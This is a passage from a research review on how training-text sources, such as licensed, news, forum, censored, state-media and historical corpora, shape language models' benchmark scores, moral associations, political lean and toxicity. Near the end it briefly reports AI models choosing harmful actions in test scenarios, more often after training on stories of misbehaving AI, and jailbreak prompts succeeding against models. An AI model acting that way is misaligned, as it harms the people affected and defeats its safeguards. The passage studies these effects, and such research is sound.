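| Benchmark | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Five comparable models | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Three comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
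| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 70.3 to 77.6 | 64.4 | 73.4 to 76.2 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 76.0 to 78.0 | 72.5 | 76.7 to 77.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.4 | 57.2 to 63.3 | 64.0 | 61.8 to 66.6 |
| SocialIQA | 50.8 | 46.9 to 50.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 to 51.6 |

More training did not remove the deficit on HellaSwag and PIQA. On SocialIQA, however, both Comma models came out ahead of every comparable model.

That lead is too small to count as a real advantage. When Kandpal and colleagues repeated the one-trillion-token run with different settings and mixtures, the SocialIQA score varied between 48.6 and 51.2. The comparison models also differ from Comma in more than their training text, so they are not strictly matched.

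Task data in the training set may also have raised Comma's SocialIQA score. The Common Pile contains a small collection of task datasets, one of which draws on ATOMIC, the database behind the SocialIQA questions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, leaving out the whole collection did not lower the SocialIQA score, which went from 39.4 to 39.8. The larger models trained on far more of this material, so the small experiment does not rule out an effect on them.

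Still, Comma fell behind on HellaSwag but not on SocialIQA, which suggests that openly licensed text does not leave a model badly informed about motives and feelings. This result may not carry over to a corpus restricted to institutional text, because Comma's training text included not only novels but also a great deal of StackExchange, which such a corpus would lose.

### One model for each register

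Myntti and colleagues came closer to isolating register. They took English web pages from HPLT 2.0, used the automatic register labels to separate them, and trained one model on each register. Every model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. For registers with less text than that, the model went through the same pages more than once, about three times in the case of speech. The table gives the average accuracy over nine benchmarks, which include the six above:

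| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Instructions and recipes | 44.7 |
| Opinion, such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 44.7 |
| Narrative, meaning news and blogs together | 44.1 |
| Informational pages, such as wikis | 43.7 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| Speech, such as interviews | 42.2 |
| News alone | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3 |
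| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7 |

News did surprisingly badly for text that professionals write and edit. It makes up roughly three quarters of the narrative register, so replacing about a quarter of the news with blogs and other narratives seems to have added more than two points. News helped with MMLU, though, probably because newspapers cover politics, business and science.

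The registers also had different strengths. The model trained on instructions was among the best on PIQA and HellaSwag, which fits Comma's weakness on those tests, but among the worst on CommonsenseQA. The narrative and opinion models did well on SocialIQA, and the opinion model was also strong on CommonsenseQA. SocialIQA scores again changed little, with even the most improved models gaining only about three points over training.

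In a second experiment, Myntti and colleagues mixed registers in equal parts while keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. A mixture of instructions, descriptions and pages that combine instruction with information averaged 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the average to 47.5%, above FineWeb's 46.6%. Adding narrative made little difference, at 47.2%. Adding forum discussion then lowered the average to 46.4%, and also adding speech left it almost unchanged at 46.5%.

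When the researchers added conversation to the training data of a model that had none, its average fell, while adding reviews and opinion blogs raised it. This is evidence against the view that a licensed corpus mainly lacks conversation. Reviews and blogs are informal and personal, but one person writes them for readers and usually explains what happened and why they liked or disliked it, which people in a conversation often leave out.

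Conversational text may still be useful for training, though. The total number of tokens was fixed, so adding forum text meant removing text from other registers. Myntti and colleagues say that forum text may be harmful in itself or may just be less useful than what it replaced. The averages also include science exams, which chat is unlikely to help with. And because web text contains little private talk, the experiment tested forums and public speaking but not whether a model would benefit from private conversation, such as neighbours talking on the stairs.

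The benchmarks are also a poor test of the argument for conversation. That argument is mainly about how often things happen, such as how many late parties end without a complaint, and a multiple-choice question with one obviously sensible answer does not measure frequency.

### Newspapers and novels in Norway

A Norwegian experiment seems at first to contradict the result on news. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models, with the consent of rights holders, to measure how this material affected their performance.

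The researchers trained a model on a base corpus of 40 billion words of web pages, public-domain books and newspapers, government reports and other text available without a publisher's agreement. They then made nine copies of the model, trained each further on a different selection of publishers' books and newspapers, and added up the scores for nine skills. Newspapers raised the total by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%.

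The total hides large differences between skills. These are the scores for some of them:

| Model | Norwegian language | Translation | Commonsense | Fairness and truthfulness | Total for nine skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.3 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 53.5 | 414.0 |
| Base and newspapers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 440.4 |
| Base and nonfiction | 52.5 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 56.5 | 427.4 |
| Base and fiction | 41.2 | 37.3 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 408.2 |
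| Base and translated books | 43.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 409.5 |

The gain from newspapers came from Norwegian language and translation, while scores on the other tasks fell overall. Newspapers lowered the score on commonsense questions by about two points, and fiction raised it by one and a half. The disagreement with Myntti and colleagues is therefore mostly about what to measure. Training on news helps a model learn correct Norwegian, but neither study suggests that it helps with everyday knowledge.

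The comparison with the base model is not entirely fair, because each of the nine copies had extra training. Comparisons among the copies are more reliable, although the fiction collection was smaller than the newspaper collection and was repeated more often in training. Fairness and truthfulness is the only skill here that touches on values. Its score combines a test for bias with a test of common misconceptions, so a change in the score does not show which test result changed.

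### Formal and informal French in Québec

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) tested whether formal or informal text is better for learning regional expressions. They trained nine existing models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a little further on 30 million tokens of Québec French. The formal text came from public-domain literature, Wikipedia articles about Québec and the newspaper *Le Soleil*. The informal text came from forums, social media, YouTube comments and recorded speech. The models then had to pick the meaning of each regional expression from ten choices.

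Models trained on the formal versions scored 5.3 points higher on average than those trained on people's own informal writing, which made eight of the nine models worse than they had been before. CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, gained the most, rising from 27.5 to 35.7 with formal text but only to 28.2 with informal text.

Formality was probably not the cause. Using CroissantLLM and the full mixture of sources, Khan and colleagues left out one kind of text at a time and kept the amount of training the same:

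| Text left out | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|
| None | 33.7 |
| Literature | 28.3 |
| Wikipedia | 33.8 |
| News | 34.8 |
| Forums and social media | 34.9 |
| Speech and YouTube comments | 33.7 |

Only literature had much effect. Khan and colleagues suspect that older literary works contain many of the traditional expressions in the test, which modern writing of any kind may rarely use. If so, the test favours models trained on old books over models trained on the way people in Québec talk now. The informal text also had little variety, since about two thirds of it came from a single forum and only 0.7 million tokens were recorded speech. Training on it still improved all nine models' understanding of expressions from standard French, by 5.0 points on average.

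Training on formal text brought a gain but also lowered some scores. CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 56.2 to 37.7, although that test had only 178 questions. The two models that knew the most regional expressions before this training got slightly worse at them.

Together with the Norwegian results, this suggests that novels are a better source than newspapers for the kinds of everyday knowledge in these tests. A developer with a limited budget for licences would probably get more of that knowledge from a publisher's fiction list than from a newspaper archive, even though the archive is recent and about real people.

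### Small models and uncontroversial questions

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares nine corpora, including Comma and Common Corpus, at four model sizes between 0.13 and 1.7 billion parameters. MixtureVitae, a permissively licensed corpus, ranks near the bottom at the smallest size but matches FineWeb-Edu at the largest. Even 1.7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and 28 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what developers now use.

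More training can also shrink the effect of a corpus. In Norway, de la Rosa and colleagues trained one model from scratch on the base corpus plus all the publishers' material, with some extra web text and code. It scored 6.7% higher than a model trained on the base corpus alone. The lead fell to 2.9% after both models trained on about 5,000 instructions. It was only 0.6% when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had already trained on a large amount of mostly English text. A gap in a licensed corpus could therefore matter less for a finished assistant than for a small base model, at least for the skills these tests cover.

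Most of the tests are in English, and even the Norwegian commonsense questions are adapted from the English CommonsenseQA. Common sense about a spilled dinner probably varies little between countries, but what a guest should do about it may vary a good deal. On a benchmark in one language with one right answer per question, any such variation would count as error.

The larger problem is that these benchmarks measure knowledge on which nearly everyone agrees. Sap and colleagues discarded questions when the workers who checked them reached no majority. This was sensible for a test with right answers, but it removed the cases where people see a situation differently. The wrong answers are also often absurd. A model trained on noise ordinances and one trained on tenants' forums could both predict that Alex will mop the floor, yet disagree on whether one loud party a year is worth a complaint.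 To find such a difference, researchers would have to give matched models questions on which people disagree and compare their answers with those of different groups of people.

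## Training experiments on values, politics and toxicity

The closest experiments vary the training text and measure moral associations, political leanings or rude language. Most of them take a finished model and train it further on a chosen corpus, which takes far less compute than pretraining from scratch. The model keeps much of what it learned before, so a small change does not prove that the new text would have a small effect on a model trained on nothing else.

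### Moral associations in books, news and constitutions

Much of the early work used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers compare two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

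Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, applied this to moral questions. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into 512 numbers, to compare a question with two opposite answers. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the embedding of "Should I kill people?", $\mathbf{a}$ that of "Yes, you should" and $\mathbf{b}$ that of "No, you should not", the score is

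$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{q}) - \cos(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{q}).$$

A positive score means the question is closer to the "yes" than to the "no". Because the wording affects the score, they averaged it over ten forms of the question, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". In an invented example, "Should I play drums at midnight?" has a similarity of 0.61 with the "yes" and 0.66 with the "no", which gives a score of −0.05. If the other nine forms average −0.03, the average over all ten is −0.032.

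The encoder took some account of context, scoring "kill time" at 0.009 and "kill people" at −0.047, but it scored "eat animal products" even lower, at −0.061. The score also depends partly on how pleasant the words are, since describing the victims as good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny raised the score for "harm people" from −0.058 to 0.019.

Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the encoder separately on news, on books from different centuries, and on a corpus that combined four religious sources with the constitutions of 193 countries. They ranked roughly 125 actions by their score in each. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the most approved:

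| Action | News, 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books, 1510–1699 | Books, 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to church | 27 | 11 | 110 | 57 |
| Love my parents | 70 | 35 | 18 | 44 |
| Kill time | 1 | 16 | 63 | 24 |
| Travel to Germany | 45 | 2 | 21 | 32 |
| Be moral | 53 | 121 | 19 | 113 |
| Kill people | 84 | 67 | 75 | 122 |

Some of these ranks make sense, such as churchgoing ranking high in the religious and constitutional corpus. Others are hard to believe. Being moral ranks near the bottom in that corpus, and travelling to Germany ranks second although it is never mentioned there. Churchgoing ranks near the bottom in books from 1510 to 1699, when English law mostly required it. Schramowski and colleagues report that killing people is extremely negative in every corpus, but it ranks near the middle in two of these four.

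The corpora also differ in size, from 168,000 sentences of religious and constitutional text to 231 million from 19th-century books. Because the religious texts and constitutions form one corpus, the experiment cannot show what constitutions alone would teach. The encoder had already learned from forums, news and Wikipedia before this retraining.

In a follow-up, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) produced a better measure by looking for a single "moral direction" in the embeddings of BERT, a language model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They embedded questions about actions such as stealing and helping, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. This direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and the position of a new phrase along it correlated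 strongly with the judgements of 29 students and of a larger group of online workers.

So a model can learn to tell widely approved actions from widely condemned ones without much forum text. That distinction is easy to learn, though, because encyclopaedias and novels both make clear that people disapprove of theft. Neither study shows whether such text is enough to teach a model about norms on which people disagree.

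### Censored encyclopaedias and state media

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, chose a subject on which two large corpora clearly differ. China blocks Chinese-language Wikipedia, and most people in mainland China use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia with about 16 times as many entries. Baidu Baike's contributors must register under their real names, and reviewers check every edit before it appears. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, contributors may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error.

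They compared word embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopaedia with the same algorithm, and added a third set trained on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. For each word $t$ related to a concept such as democracy, they calculated

$$s(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P} \cos(t, p) - \operatorname{mean}_{n \in N} \cos(t, n),$$

where $P$ is a set of positive words and $N$ a set of negative ones. In one version, the positive words concerned stability and prosperity and the negative ones chaos and decline, since Chinese propaganda often contrasts the two. The other version used a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. The effect size is the difference between two corpora's average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative number means that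 the concept has less favourable associations than in Wikipedia.

| Concept | Baidu Baike, stability or chaos | Baidu Baike, general | *People's Daily*, stability or chaos | *People's Daily*, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.97 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
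| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The results for collective action, which includes protests and petitions, are the most relevant to dissent. Words for collective action were closer to chaos in both Baidu Baike and the newspaper than in Wikipedia, but there was no clear difference on the general dictionary. The texts seem to associate protest specifically with disorder, not with bad things in general.

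Yang and Roberts expected dissidents to have worse associations in both Chinese sources, but the results were mixed. They suspect that the censored sources contain too little about these people for the embeddings to be informative. Of the 18 dissidents on their list, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. If they are right, leaving people out of a corpus gives a model weak associations with them, which could be positive or negative, rather than making it hostile to them.

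To see whether the differences had practical effects, Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines, drawn from a sample of 5,000, but used word embeddings from different corpora. On more than 9,000 new headlines, the best type of program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, but the errors differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the programs rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. A simpler program with Baidu Baike's embeddings gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

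The gaps were small in the best program, and the gap for elections could have been due to chance. Even so, two corpora can produce nearly equal accuracy but different political errors. This is a reason not to infer much about values from the benchmarks in the previous section.

Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship because the two encyclopaedias have different contributors, who know different things and may censor themselves to different degrees.

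Both later joined the *Nature* study *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026). According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of state media articles, Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora. They also showed that further pretraining on this material makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government. The second finding matters more because it comes from changing the training text, not just from comparing two existing sources.

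State media publish a large amount of institutional text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* provides an open dataset of 118 million articles. Many governments want foreigners to read their news, so a developer may find it easier to get permission from a state news agency than from an independent newspaper. Selecting text by permission alone could therefore increase the share of state media in a corpus.

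Training on crawled web pages does not guarantee a wider range of views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language web pages by topic as well as by source, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's account of some subjects. The remaining pages can therefore suggest a consensus that does not exist. The filter removes official claims but cannot add the views that nobody in Russia could safely publish.

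It would be a mistake to extend these findings to all official text, since parliamentary records include the opposition's speeches.

### Partisan news and partisan forums

In democracies, a licensed corpus can lean politically because of which newspapers agree to a licence. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such a lean by further training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three came from news and three from Reddit, and each group had a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centre corpus. The centre corpus for Reddit came from communities that were not about politics. The researchers first removed text that a classifier labelled hateful, because they wanted to test the effect of partisan but otherwise acceptable text.

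Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements. The test gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I [blank] with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response, which another program classified.

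Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. More partisan text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes.

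Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit had more influence on social values because its users argue more about social issues, whereas newspapers cover more economics. If so, replacing forums with news would change which subjects shape a model's political views, but would not necessarily weaken those views.

Political lean also affected practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, and on one dataset their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 88.3% and 88.8%. The version trained on left-leaning news detected hate against Black people better than the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text (89.9% against 88.0%), but was slightly worse on hate against white people (86.2% against 86.9%). In a similar test, models were better at spotting misinformation from outlets with the opposite political lean. Combining the models worked better than using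 any one of them, which supports licensing newspapers with different political views.

These are old models, and the political compass is a crude measure. Critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and its questions mostly reflect Western politics.

### Does well-edited text make a model polite?

A developer might expect text from professional publishers to make a model less abusive. Most studies of this measure *toxicity* with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. Perspective makes systematic mistakes, such as overrating toxicity in African American English. It also measures manner more than values, so a courteous essay arguing that a minority should lose the right to vote could be rated less toxic than an angry post defending that minority.

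Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They had five models continue each opening 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. The last two rows of the table are the same model, CTRL, in two modes:

| Model | Training text | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
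|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked on Reddit | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web mode | Many sources | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | Many sources | 44% | 82% |

CTRL, the model in the last row, was trained on many kinds of text, although Gehman and colleagues at one point describe it as trained on just Wikipedia, which would make it the best test here of heavily edited text. Its developers put a code at the start of each training document to mark the source, and a user can put the code for Wikipedia before a prompt to get text in that style. The row therefore shows how well a request for encyclopaedic style prevents toxicity in a model also trained on other kinds of text.

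Without a prompt, CTRL was much less toxic in Wikipedia mode than the other models. Most of this advantage disappeared when it was asked to continue half a sentence from a web page. This fits the earlier picture of a model as a mixture of registers. The Wikipedia control code gives Wikipedia's register more weight, but the prompt shifts weight back to the registers in which such sentences occur.

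GPT-1, the model trained on books, did worst. Its corpus was mainly self-published novels, so it is a poor guide to books from publishers, although professionally edited novels also contain insults in their dialogue. The models also differ in size and design, so the table cannot show that books caused the difference.

In another, more informative test, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on either the non-toxic or the toxic part of a collection of web documents. The rate of toxic continuations after harmless openings fell from 48% to 23% with the non-toxic documents and rose to 77% with the toxic ones. All the documents came from the open web, so a model does not need institutional text to become much less toxic.

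### What filters do to toxic output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, avoided the problem of earlier training by pretraining 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They changed the training text in one respect at a time. Some models trained on versions of C4, the cleaned web crawl, and others on versions of the mixed-source Pile. The quality filter kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers measured how much toxic text each model produced and, after some further training on labelled examples, how well it recognized toxic text by others. The last two columns give changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus:

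| Change to the corpus | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, strict toxicity filter | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| C4, moderate toxicity filter | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| C4, least toxic pages removed | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |
| C4, low-quality pages removed | 73% | +11% | +1.2% |
| C4, highest-quality pages removed | 73% | +10% | −0.9% |
| Pile without books | 93% | −6% | −1.3% |
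| Pile without Wikipedia | 98% | +4% | −0.4% |
| Pile without legal text | 91% | +1% | −0.4% |
| Pile without chat, email, subtitles and similar text | 99% | +0.4% | +0.1% |

Filtering the training data for toxicity reduced toxic output but made the models somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity. Quality filtering did not reduce toxic output, partly because the quality classifier and Perspective, the toxicity classifier, measure different things. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile, but also the most profanity, sexual content and toxicity.

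Longpre and colleagues' evidence that quality filtering makes a model more toxic is weaker than it looks. Much of the increase comes from one of three tests, in which the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points on each figure. Removing the best pages raised toxic output by about as much as removing the worst. The researchers also trained each model only once. It is safer to conclude that quality filtering does not reduce toxicity than that it increases it.

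The results for whole sources have the same weakness, and removing a small source is unlikely to change much. Chat, email and the other material in the last row made up about 1% of the Pile, so the tiny effect of removing it does not show that chat is harmless.

### Good prose and good values

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, came closer to separating the quality of the writing from the values it expresses. They briefly fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. The answers followed positions the researchers had set out on eight sensitive subjects, using American and international human rights law. For example, the answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. Only ten of the questions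 dealt directly with subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered topics such as history, science and housing policy.

To check whether the improvement came simply from training on good writing, Solaiman and Dennison trained a control version on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that were about as long as the answers and not selected for any point of view. On new questions about the sensitive subjects, the control was less toxic than the original GPT-3 but more toxic than the version trained on the targeted answers. Human raters who did not know which model had written what also found that the targeted version matched the intended positions significantly better.

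The control improved less than the targeted version, so good prose alone was not enough to produce the full improvement. The control's smaller improvement suggests that edited text discourages insults, perhaps by moving the model towards registers in which they are rare. But edited text does not by itself remove prejudices that can be expressed in calm language. When Solaiman and Dennison asked the models for words describing various groups, larger control models still associated Muslims with terrorism, and control models described women mostly by their looks. The targeted version did better but had new biases, such as a tendency to call women tomboys.

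The comparison slightly favours the targeted version, because its training texts were questions and answers, like the test, while the control passages were fragments of longer works. Some of its advantage may come from training on the test's format. A control trained on 80 equally well-written answers on neutral subjects would have shown whether it did. The test was also small, with five questions per subject and three answers to each from every model.

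### The case for keeping some bad data

Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained on less toxic text becomes worse at recognizing toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model that represents toxicity clearly is easier to correct later, so some toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic.

The argument depends on how a model represents concepts. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's internal activations, but a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the *entanglement* of concept $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, by its largest overlap with any other concept:

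$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informality, suppressing toxicity will also suppress informality. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with other features, and adding examples of the rare ones reduced the overlap.

Li and colleagues then pretrained language models with a billion parameters. All of them trained on the same text from C4. Some also trained on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and these posts made up 5% to 25% of their training text. More 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. It also made toxic text easier to identify from their activations, which supports the claim about clearer representation.

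They next tried several ways to reduce toxicity. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another, *steering*, shifts some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. They also tried two standard kinds of post-training, which use either good example answers or pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts:

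| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | With 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | With 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |

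The model trained partly on 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but was less toxic after every treatment. The advantage was small after training on example answers and large after training on pairs. For most treatments, 10% to 15% of 4chan text worked best, and larger shares reduced the benefit.

Strong steering looks better in the table than it is, because it damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the C4 model's. A fairer comparison is between settings that did about equal damage, which are medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the C4 model. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model keeps a clear advantage and loses almost none of its ability to predict text.

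Even if the result holds for larger models, the abuse in the 4chan posts may have little to do with it. The posts are also informal and argumentative, and they added to the total amount of training text. Li and colleagues did not train a model with the same amount of civil forum discussion, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from register or additional text. This omission matters for licensed corpora because a developer might get permission for civil discussion much more easily than for 4chan. Licensed corpora contain some hateful material in old newspapers and books, but it may be too formal to help a model recognize modern abuse.

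The benefit also depends on steering, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave that out and get the more toxic version. Without steering, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards succeeded about 80% of the time whether or not the training text included 4chan. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model.

Good evidence supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models were resistant to learning the missing material from up to 300 million tokens of further training, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities.

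The two results are compatible. A model that was not trained on the details of a dangerous procedure has a lot to learn before it can give them. Insults are short and common, and the model trained on C4 could still produce them, even though that corpus was filtered. Norms are probably more like insults. To handle an angry tenant well, a model needs to recognize anger and contempt, so removing every example of them seems likely to do more harm than good.

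### Separating source, topic and viewpoint

These experiments are easier to compare by what each one held constant. Few came close to changing a single property of the text:

| Comparison | Roughly constant | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia | Kind of text | Viewpoint, omitted subjects, contributors |
| Left-leaning and right-leaning news | Kind of text | Viewpoint, probably choice of stories |
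| News and Reddit text with the same lean | Broad political lean | Source, register, subjects |
| Toxic and non-toxic web documents | Open web as source | Toxicity, probably subjects |
| Targeted answers and control passages in PALMS | Length, quality of writing | Values, subjects, format |
| C4 with and without 4chan | All the C4 text | Toxicity, register, subjects, amount of text |

The evidence is strongest for viewpoint. Models shifted left or right with the political lean of their training text even when the kind of publication stayed the same. Yang and Roberts found similar associations in a censored encyclopaedia and a Party newspaper, although the two are written in quite different registers. A newer experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also kept the subject constant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems to a pretraining corpus. Documents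 in which the systems behaved well reduced the rate at which the models chose harmful actions in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, while documents in which they behaved badly increased it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Topic probably explains some of the apparent effect of source. Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did, but the gap might have been much smaller if newspapers had covered the same social issues at the same length. None of these studies shows a clear separate effect of institutional publication. Source, subject and style all change together in the comparison of GPT-1 with GPT-2, the Moral Choice Machine rankings and the removal of whole sources from the Pile, so none of these can isolate such an effect.

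Researchers could now test this more directly. They could have a language model rewrite forum threads about noisy neighbours in the style of tribunal decisions, keeping every opinion, reason and outcome. They could then train matched models on the two versions, which would differ mainly in register. A third model, trained on real tribunal decisions about similar disputes, would show how much more changes when an institution also chooses which disputes to record. The researchers would need to check the rewrites carefully, because a language model asked to write like a tribunal may leave out some opinions, such as a neighbour's view that the whole complaint is ridiculous.

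## Models trained only on historical publications

Some developers have already trained large models on almost entirely institutional text, because they wanted models without information about the modern world. They train a *historical model* from scratch, only on text published before a chosen date. For a text from 1890 to reach such a model, a publisher or official printer usually had to issue it, a library had to keep it, and somebody had to choose it for scanning. Most conversations and private notes of the time were never printed.

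The text is also free to use. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) ended the corpus for their historical model, talkie, in 1930 because works up to that year are in the public domain in the United States.

Historical models are the closest thing to a natural experiment on institutional text, but their training text is old as well as institutional, so the effects of age and source are confounded. If such a model completes a sentence by condemning married women who take paid jobs, most people in 1900 may have condemned them, or the condemnation may have come mainly from the kind of people who published books. Comparing the model with one trained on today's web cannot settle this, because the two corpora differ in both date and source.

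Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tentatively concluded that imitating the past convincingly may require pretraining a model on period text rather than adapting a modern one. When they gave a modern model examples of period prose, its output did not match the style of the period. Further training on such prose made the output convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

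### What the historical corpora contain

TypewriterLM comes closest to a model trained on a single library's collection. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Books that Harvard Library digitised supply 97.68% of the tokens, and British Library books another 1.69%. Hansard and the Old Bailey trial reports, which record people speaking, together make up 0.43%. Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books that scored high for scanning quality, which probably removed more cheap, badly printed books than expensive ones.

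Talkie, released in April 2026, is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens from before 1931. Its corpus is also broader, covering newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law as well as books. Talkie is especially useful because it has a twin trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. According to the models' download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training.

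In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918 and trained three small models on them, the largest with 349 million parameters. Periodical issues make up 94.2% of the scanned documents, so the corpus is mostly press, unlike TypewriterLM's, which is mostly books. One library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków, digitised 78.6% of the text, so anything it didn't collect is scarce in the corpus.

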